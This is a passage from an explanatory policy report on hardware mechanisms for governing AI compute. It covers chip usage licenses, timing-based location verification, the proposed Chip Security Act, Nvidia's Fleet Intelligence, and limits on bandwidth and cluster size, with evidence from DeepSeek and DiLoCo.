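| 14 days | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
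| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These figures assume that the owner has no spare licenses. One unused license per chip would double them. They also leave out computation done before the refusal. If the owner of the 10,000 chips had already used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, the last 14 days would be enough to bring the total past 10²⁵ FLOP.

Large clusters need much shorter licenses. If the remaining compute of 100,000 chips must stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, a license could last no more than about three days, and for 10²⁴ FLOP, no more than seven hours. The eFuses in the firmware design could not support either duration, since 100 three-day licenses would run out in ten months.

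Shorter licenses make outages more damaging. If the license server fails or someone cuts the connection to it, chips with one-day licenses all stop within a day, whereas chips with 14-day licenses stop gradually over two weeks. Renewing early provides a margin, but a chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew, so any extra time that protects a lawful owner during an outage also lets a violator compute for longer after a refusal.

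*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as backup ways to send them. Good backups are better than longer licenses because they protect lawful owners without giving a refused owner more time. They don't fully solve the problem of restarts, though, because a chip in this design loses its allowance when the power fails and needs a new license to work again, even if its last one had 13 days left. After a power cut at a large data center, thousands of chips could need new licenses from the key holder at once.

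The key holder doesn't have to give everyone the same license. An established cloud company that accepts inspections could get a two-week license, and a new buyer in a country with a smuggling problem could get a one-day license. O'Gara and colleagues treat offline licensing as a future option if the risks of AI development justify it or the chip owners are less trusted. Varying the license length would reduce the harm from outages, but it would also leave the largest clusters with the most remaining compute if regulators later wanted a general pause.

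### A proposed US licensing law

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, wants to make usage licenses compulsory in the United States. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he originally aimed to track exported chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper license under export controls. It described the second goal as more technologically complex.

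The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. In a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to the news site Infobae, that bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that Foster's party is due to take control of the House on January 3. That should improve the bill's chances there.

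More recent news has been about two measures that concern chips' location rather than licensing, and neither would shut down a diverted chip. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported at the end of November that Nvidia would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

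Foster's description doesn't cover what happens after a processor connects. If the processor checks its license only then, an owner could keep it running for months on a single approval. To have the same effect as Petrie's designs, a law would have to require an allowance that runs out and set a maximum length for it.

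## Verifying where chips are

Location verification is closer to routine use than licensing is. Engineers have tried it on existing chips, Nvidia distributes software that reports where its chips are, and Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported chips. A successful test can show that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, rather than China. It doesn't show who is using the chip, and a failed test doesn't switch the chip off.

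*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several ways to locate a chip. It found that GPS can place a device to within about 3 meters, but that an attacker can fake its signals for as little as $200. GPS signals also often fail to get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. Measuring signals from nearby cell towers and wifi routers can be accurate to between 50 and 500 meters, but this relies on insecure protocols and would typically require adding an antenna to the chip. IAPS prefers timing messages between the chip and distant servers. This is accurate only to between about 10 and 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

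### Turning time into distance

The test adds a timer to the attestation exchange. A landmark, a trusted server at a known location, starts the timer when it sends the chip a nonce and stops it when the signed reply arrives. If the signature is genuine, the verifier uses the round-trip time to calculate the farthest the chip could be from the landmark.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

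maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from a landmark to a chip and back, it has covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the landmark. Light in ordinary optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
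|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use the speed of light in fiber and call it conservative. That is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic, but a state could build a chain of radio links or lay hollow-core fiber, both of which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. A verifier worried about states should therefore use the larger distance calculated from the vacuum speed.

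How quickly a chip must respond to show that it is outside a country depends on how far the landmark is from that country. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms can't be in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a local landmark in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. The response time includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 to 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

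Several landmarks can narrow the area. Each one draws a circle around itself, and the chip must be somewhere in the overlap.

### Why owners can add delay but not remove it

A chip's owner can make it look farther away by delaying its reply, so a chip in Singapore could pass for one almost anywhere. The owner can't make it look closer than it is, because the chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it, and the signature then takes time to travel back. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Singapore.

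A slow reply does not show where a chip is. The chip may be in a forbidden country, its owner may be adding delay, or its connection may be bad. The verifier therefore has to put the burden on the owner by treating late or missing replies as failed tests. AI Frontiers notes that a long delay leaves a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could itself alert a regulator.

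Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that owners could shorten the measured response time by using dark fiber, meaning private optical lines without other people's traffic. This could make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not if the verifier uses the physical limit on signal speed. Suppose ordinary messages take 20 ms to travel 1,000 km and back because they take detours and wait in queues. The verifier might then assume that a 10 ms reply came from 500 km away, when a chip with a direct fiber line could have sent it from 1,000 km away.

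Using the physical limit avoids this error but makes every circle larger, so the verifier needs landmarks closer to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be, so that the verifier knows which landmark should receive a fast reply. The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controls one can report false times.

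### Copied keys

A copied key defeats the timing test, as it defeats any attestation. A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can load it onto a cheap computer in Singapore, send the chip to China, and have the computer respond to the test in the chip's place. One computer could do this for thousands of chips.

Without the key, the computer in Singapore would have to forward each nonce to the chip in China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the distance. The test therefore depends on how hard it is to extract a key. Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is inside the chip, according to Nvidia's documents, and that it is very small and difficult to remove. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip unless a firmware flaw offered an easier way to get the keys.

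In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key. These differences affect how quickly each part of the chip responds, and they are much harder to copy than a key. Their method recognized previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay fingerprinted GPUs by timing how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. The fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. It also distinguished perfectly between two chips, but these were different products, and a smuggler would more likely substitute a chip of the same model.

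Fingerprints are also hard to combine with timing. A full set of memory measurements on one of Nvidia's B200 chips took about 2.5 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a 10 ms exchange, so the chip couldn't include a new fingerprint in the timed reply. A nearby computer might answer the timing test while the distant chip supplied the fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay say their system is not tamper-proof and describe its checks as suited to cooperative hosts.

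### Tests so far

Supporters of location verification often point to a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported as successful. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 version rudimentary and give no figures for its accuracy or failure rate. The demonstration is evidence that an existing chip can take part in location verification, but not that verification would work across thousands of data centers whose owners may be trying to cheat.

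For their best test, Alpay and Alpay rented a B200 from a cloud company and used volunteers' measuring devices around the world to time messages to it. Of the 169 devices that got an answer, one reported an impossibly short time, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location, and the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data center the company claimed. The closest device got its answer in 0.79 ms, which by itself put the machine within 79 km of that device. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

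Their other tests show how much the result depends on nearby landmarks. An older V100 had no reliable landmark as close as the B200's, and its tightest circle had a radius of 298 km, compared with 79 km for the B200. The measurements placed the V100 within 270 km of its claimed site. When the researchers measured from a rented machine in Bulgaria to servers elsewhere, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They could rule out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

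None of these machines was trying to hide, and the timed replies came from the computers' network connections, not from signatures by the chips. The tests therefore show how precisely timing replies over the internet can locate a cooperative machine. A chip that had to sign each nonce would reply more slowly, which would enlarge the circle within which it could be.

### False alarms and chips that cannot answer

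A chip that hasn't been moved can also fail the test. If an internet company reroutes its traffic and adds 5 ms to the round trip, the circle's radius grows by 500 km, assuming the signal travels through fiber, and every chip in the data center may fail together. IAPS acknowledges that such changes can look like a chip being moved and would treat them as reasons to investigate. Congestion only lengthens a measurement, so repeating the test and keeping the shortest time removes delays from brief congestion, but it doesn't help if the new route is permanently longer.

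Lawful chips in an air-gapped data center can't respond to a landmark because they have no connection to it. The owner can carry usage licenses in on a physical drive, but carrying a nonce in by hand would take hours, so the response time couldn't be used to estimate distance. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location rules, suggests periodic on-site audits for such sites.

Avellar and Grunewald say that the test works only after chips are installed and connected to a network, so it would also miss chips diverted during shipping. A regulator could notice afterward that the chips had never reported, but only if it had a list of the chips that should have. Even then, it could not tell from a missing report whether a chip had been smuggled or was still in a warehouse.

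For these cases, someone has to check the chips in person, but smugglers can prepare for inspections. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing equipment during inspections. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can detect replicas by switching on a sample of chips and requesting attestations.

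Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. A regulator would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or another approved office nearby. This would require little technology, and a small sample could catch a large diversion. If a company had sold 200 of its 1,000 chips, a random request for 10 would include at least one missing chip about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it had sold only 10, the same request would include one about 10% of the time.

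### What it would cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The newer paper by Avellar and Grunewald, which IAPS first published in August 2026, estimates that a system at scale would cost under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the price of about $31,000 per H100 used earlier, the landmarks would cost as much each year as 80 to 400 chips.

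These figures don't include the people who would investigate failures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, found timing tests more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine timing tests with a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because an inspector who finds a chip missing from its rack may catch a copied key, while frequent timing tests can reveal chips that disappear between inspections.

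### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large groups of data center chips, overlaps with this idea. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power, temperature, errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its code. Daily attestations let customers check that their chips are genuine and run approved firmware, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, but can't attest it.

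The service's method for establishing a chip's location is less clear. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the software measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia's technical introduction doesn't mention a timing test. It describes grouping servers that customers have enrolled at the same site, and attestations that cover a chip's identity, firmware and configuration but not its location. An auditor would need to know whether the reported location comes from a measurement or from the customer.

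Nvidia first used commercial incentives to get customers to enroll. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. These companies would use it to show US government auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News reported that Nvidia would also visit customers' sites after delivery.

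The service covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take to be the world total. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor a method for verifying locations during audits. The company also had not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

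Nvidia could refuse to sell such customers more chips, which might be enough to deter a company that wants to keep growing. A company set up to smuggle one large shipment would have little to lose. It also wouldn't install the program on the smuggled chips, so the evidence against it would be chips missing from the reports, which somebody would have to find by comparing the reports with sales records.

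### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version in March 2026. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion.

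The committee's text is less specific about tracking. It requires a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and its examples include periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, interprets the text as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, any one of which would be enough. A timing test is one option, so the law could take effect without any chip ever undergoing one.

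Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which would let an owner prepare for them. The Super Micro indictment makes this a serious worry. Rehman also compares the deadlines with those in the 2025 version:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
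| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a stronger one until December 2030, though the Commerce Department could act sooner.

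The reporting rule suits the timing test because it would apply whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A missing or slow reply would therefore trigger a report, even though it would not prove that anyone moved the chip. But the text permits, and does not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, a chip that had never reported would be harder to notice.

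Industry groups opposed the bill on technical grounds. Eastland reported that Nvidia and other companies in one group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia has said software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Fleet Intelligence also weakens the objection to basic tracking. The claim that the technology is untested is stronger for determined smugglers, since nobody has published a large trial against owners who were trying to cheat.

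The bill's prospects improved in early December, when Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final version. By her description, the bill would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce might still be able to comply by requiring chip counts.

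### Acting on a failed test

In the provisions that Rehman quotes, a failed check triggers a report but doesn't disable the chip. Fleet Intelligence works the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia says the software can't serve as a kill switch, so the company couldn't use it to disable chips it found in China. Whether chips should have a kill switch is part of a wider dispute over backdoors.

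Somebody therefore has to follow up each failure, which in the United States is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. They propose using timing tests as a first filter, then sending inspectors or requesting live video where something looks wrong. The tests help an understaffed agency decide where to look, but the chips keep working until it acts, and by then it may have no power over whoever holds them.

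A usage license can remove that delay if the key holder renews it only for chips that pass the test. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip loses its allowance when it loses power, so a smuggled chip would have to pass a location test as soon as its new owner switched it on. The chip would also need to sign its license request and the landmark's nonce together. Otherwise a company could take the test with a chip in Malaysia and request the license for a chip in China.

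False alarms do much more harm when a location test controls licenses than when it only produces reports. A rerouted cable that would otherwise lead to some questions from a regulator could shut down a data center. IAPS suggests a milder response, in which the chip loses some capability, such as interconnect bandwidth, until the owner explains the failure. AI Frontiers adds that secure automatic location limits may require more extensive changes to the chips than the timing test does.

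### Remote users

A chip can be at its declared location and still serve a customer who could not legally buy it. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers and use them over the internet. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

The timing test can't detect remote use, because it measures only the delay between the chip and the landmark. A chip in Malaysia responds equally quickly whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Timing the customer's connection wouldn't help much, because a training run can continue for weeks without quick responses from the customer, and the customer can connect through a computer in another country.

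In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule that dealt with both problems. It requires export licenses (legal permits, not the signed files that keep a chip running) for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that providers may rent to Chinese companies. Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supported giving them explicit authority in law. According to The Standard, the proposed Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority.

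The rule does not cover chips inside the United States. ChinaTalk warns that it could simply move China's rented computing from Johor, in southern Malaysia, to the suburbs of Washington. Chips there would pass any check that they had not left the United States.

Enforcing a cap on rentals requires customer records, because someone has to add up what each company rents from every provider. A company can hide its total by renting through several shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter identity checks on buyers, including automated searches of corporate filings for hidden owners, and audits of how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate both as moderately effective. The identity checks take place before a sale, so they can't monitor what happens afterward. The audits are more intrusive than a timing test because the auditor has to see the provider's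 customer records.

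## Limits on bandwidth and cluster size

A location check can't show how many chips are being combined, but interconnect limits make it slow to use large numbers of chips together.

### How much data training moves

Suppose several groups of chips are training copies of the same model, which has 100 billion parameters. After each step, the groups have to average their corrections to those parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 200 GB. In a common averaging method, each group sends about that much twice, first to combine the corrections and then to share the result, for a total of about 400 GB. This takes about 1 second at 400 GB/s and 400 seconds at 1 GB/s.

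How much this delay matters depends on how long the groups compute between synchronizations. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If each group has 100 H100s running at 40% utilization and processes a million tokens per step, the computation takes 15 seconds. The table assumes the chips stop computing while they exchange data.

| Speed between groups | Synchronization | Average communication per step | Total time per step |
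|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | Every step | 1 second | 16 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | Every step | 400 seconds | 415 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | Every 500 steps | 0.8 seconds | 15.8 seconds |

With ordinary training, the slow link makes the run 26 times longer. Synchronizing every 500 steps removes almost all the delay, although it changes how the model learns.

The same 1 GB/s link would hardly affect many smaller uses. A 1,000-word chatbot answer is about 6 kB of text, so the link could carry more than 100,000 of them per second. Even the text for a large training run, perhaps 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, would take only 17 hours to transfer.

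### How a fixed set works

Kulp and colleagues' fixed set, from their RAND working paper, uses this difference between training and smaller jobs. The limit would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a group size and assembles that many chips into a pod. It authorizes each chip to connect only with the others in the pod.
2. Before exchanging data at high speed, a chip checks that the other chip belongs to the pod.
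3. Members of the pod communicate at full speed. All other traffic has to use a much slower connection.
4. The chips test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

For the second step, the chips could use signatures much as they do in an attestation. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a check for their adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity that other chips verify before sending it data. A fixed set of chips could use the same check with a membership list that never changes.

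One proposal would limit traffic outside a pod of chips to less than 1 GB/s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces it to a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment. The H100's NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, already provides fast communication inside a pod, but the limit on outside traffic does not yet exist. The taxonomy rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on a cluster's external infrastructure as achievable in the near term.

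The 1 GB/s limit also has to apply to the pod's combined traffic, which a single chip can't measure. If each of 100 chips had its own 1 GB/s allowance, the pod could divide the corrections among them and send 100 GB/s in total. The 400 GB exchange would then take 4 seconds instead of 400, and ordinary training would be only slightly slower than on an unrestricted cluster.

Enforcement is difficult for a similar reason. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches can only detect the devices directly connected to them, while the management software that monitors the whole cluster may be easy to tamper with. They suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to permitted partners. The H100 can already encrypt traffic on PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server, but NVLink would probably need similar hardware. Chipmakers have a commercial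 reason to add it, since it would also protect customers' models from theft.

An owner could try to avoid the NVLink restriction by sending data between chips over PCIe, through the server's main processor. This would be slower than a direct connection, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to slow it further. They also warn that a few compromised devices could link pods, because only the averaged corrections have to pass between them. An attacker may therefore have to defeat the protection on only a handful of chips instead of thousands, which makes a fixed set more vulnerable to expensive attacks than a mechanism that works separately on every chip.

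### The A800 and H800

The closest thing to a real test of bandwidth limits came from US export controls. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. NVLink ran at 400 GB/s on both, compared with 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100.

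A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from the test for restricted chips, so a chip's arithmetic performance alone could make it subject to the rule. Export Compliance Daily reported that, according to officials, a new measure called performance density (processing power relative to the chip's area) would capture both the A800 and the H800. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the changes were meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips.

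The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023, but it couldn't change the H800s already in China. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which describes training a leading model on 2,048 of them.

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model, called experts. The experts are spread across many chips, so this design saves arithmetic but requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek reported that, without optimization, exchanging tokens between servers would have taken about as long as the computation.

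To reduce this overhead, the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They had chips exchange data for one batch while computing on another, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. They avoided the most communication-heavy way of splitting a model during training, and sent some data as 8-bit numbers to halve its size.

DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, this comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would have exceeded the lowest training cap among the plans compared earlier (10²⁴ FLOP), but not the others.

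This is good evidence that more than halving NVLink's speed does not prevent a large training run. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a fixed set, because the H800's restriction applied mainly to traffic inside each eight-chip server. Between servers, DeepSeek had an ordinary InfiniBand network that provided 50 GB/s per chip, the same speed H100 servers typically used. The chips did not limit how many servers DeepSeek could connect.

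At 50 GB/s per chip, an eight-chip server could send 400 GB/s to other servers. A fixed set with a combined limit of 1 GB/s would allow 1/400 as much, and DeepSeek's methods would not come close to making up the difference. The run also doesn't show that the H800's slower links didn't reduce performance. DeepSeek had to set aside 20 processing units, or 15% of the chip's total, and it didn't train the same model on H100s for comparison.

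### Training with less communication

Methods that synchronize less often are a more serious threat to fixed sets. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, starts each group of chips with the same weights. The groups train separately, for example for 500 steps, then average the changes in their weights, use the result to update the shared weights and repeat the process. In the earlier example, this reduces average communication time from 400 seconds per step to 0.8.

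Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", citing later DeepMind work that reduced communication by two orders of magnitude. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect better decentralized training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licensing or location checks.

Some startups have also used these methods outside the laboratory, training models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model, which had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens using up to 14 eight-chip servers. The chips were computing 83% of the time when the servers were on several continents, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP,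 roughly 1/55 of DeepSeek's, so its success does not show that the same approach would work as well at the frontier.

Model quality can also suffer because the groups' copies of the model diverge between synchronizations. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo with up to eight groups on models of up to 10 billion parameters. Using more groups tended to make the models worse, but DiLoCo's results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew. This trend gives designers less reason to rely on the quality penalty to protect large-scale limits.

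The size of the set may turn out to be a better barrier than the speed of its outside link. In basic DiLoCo, each group needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers used in training, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the set's size limits the model's size:

| H100s in a set | Total memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
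|---|---|---|
| 8 | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters |
| 16 | 1.28 TB | 80 billion parameters |
| 100 | 8 TB | 500 billion parameters |
| 1,000 | 80 TB | 5 trillion parameters |

In practice, the limits would be somewhat lower because training also needs memory for intermediate results. Owners could raise the limits by using more compact number formats or by storing some of the data in the server's main memory, which is slower.

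Smaller sets also force a violator to coordinate more groups. A project with 32,000 H100s would have 32 groups with sets of 1,000 chips, but 2,000 groups with sets of 16. Both are well above the numbers of groups that Charles and colleagues tested. A fixed set of 16 chips is therefore a much stronger limit than one of 1,000, but it also severely restricts lawful users.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

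Inference, or running a finished model, can use separate copies that don't need to communicate. If the model fits in a single fixed set, a company with 1,000 sets can serve 1,000 times as many customers as a company with one. The cap therefore does little to limit how widely people use a model, or to stop a developer from running thousands of copies as researchers or hackers.

Developers can also spread reinforcement learning across sets. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Copies of the model in other sets can generate the attempts, and they need new weights only occasionally. Sending the 100-billion-parameter model's 200 GB of weights takes 200 seconds at 1 GB/s, which is tolerable if the copies work for an hour between updates.

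If generating attempts takes 80% of the computation, a developer could adjust the weights on one set of 1,000 chips and generate attempts on 4,000 chips in other sets, so a limit of 1,000 chips per set would allow a training run on 5,000. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with this division of work on computers scattered around the world. A bandwidth cap therefore becomes less useful as developers spend more of their training computation on reinforcement learning.

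The cap can still harm lawful users. DeepSeek's recommended setup for generating V3's answers uses at least 320 chips, because spreading the model's experts across many chips makes each chip more efficient. A company limited to sets of 100 chips could run the model, but not in this arrangement. Scientists who simulate the climate or new materials may also need large, fast clusters, and a chip that only measures traffic can't distinguish their work from a forbidden training run.

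No one seems to know which speed would stop frontier training without hurting these users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of the question. The 2023 US executive order set the threshold in its reporting rule for large clusters at 100 Gbit/s, or 12.5 GB/s. A cluster with links just below that speed could exchange the example's 400 GB in about 32 seconds, so that threshold would be a poor guide for a cap meant to prevent training.

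### Capping arithmetic instead

A manufacturer can also limit how quickly each chip calculates. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much slower arithmetic but full-speed NVLink. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, an improved version of the H100.

The export rule scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, well above the threshold, which DIGITIMES noted stayed at 4,800 in 2023. Chips can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a seller can't get under the threshold by advertising a different format. A cap that counted only 16-bit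 operations would miss much of the work in DeepSeek's run, which relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic. Disabling 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve a chip's peak speed but still leave it able to train models.

A buyer can compensate for slow arithmetic by connecting more chips. Six H20s do arithmetic about as fast as one H200, and their fast links make them easy to combine. An arithmetic cap therefore works better if chips can only be connected within a fixed set. A set of 1,000 H20s would have about the computing power of 167 H200s, and its owner couldn't easily enlarge it.

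*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes slowing chips only when necessary. The researchers simulated an A100 and restricted parts of the memory system that supply data to the processing units. Cutting one cache to an eighth of its capacity slowed prompt reading by up to 80% but barely affected answer writing. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold slowed answer writing but barely affected prompt reading. These results suggest that a chip could slow particular kinds of work, though the researchers tested only inference. Someone also has to decide when to trigger the slowdown, and the researchers assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip.

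### What a fixed cap gains and loses

A fixed cap doesn't need a key holder after the sale, so no one can steal a key that raises the limit, and a failed license server can't shut down a data center. This may also make the cap more acceptable to foreign buyers, because the seller has no power over their computers once the chips arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject remote shutdown because it gives another country that power.

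However, the manufacturer has to predict which limit will still be appropriate years later. If chips become twice as fast, the manufacturer would have to halve the number in each new set to keep the compute limit constant. Aguirre warns in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that the hardware needed for powerful AI could eventually become "uncomfortably small". Better training methods also weaken the limits on sets already sold, which the manufacturer can't tighten.

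Fixed limits also can't be loosened for a trustworthy customer. After the United States opened H200 sales to China, companies there could buy faster chips, but the H20s they already owned stayed slow. Aguirre suggests letting pairs of chips communicate only with explicit permission from a governor. This would allow the limits to change, but would again require someone to hold the keys.

Replacing failed chips may still require the key holder. If 5% of the chips in a set of 1,000 fail each year, only about 774 will still work after five years. The manufacturer could include spares, but the owner might use them to enlarge the set from the start. Without spares, someone has to authorize replacements, and O'Gara and colleagues list doing this securely as an unsolved problem.

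## A second processor that enforces changeable rules

A manufacturer can't tighten the limit on a fixed set of chips after selling it, and that limit restricts only which chips can exchange data quickly. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is meant to avoid both problems. It is a small general-purpose computer that would check the accelerator's work against rules that can be changed.

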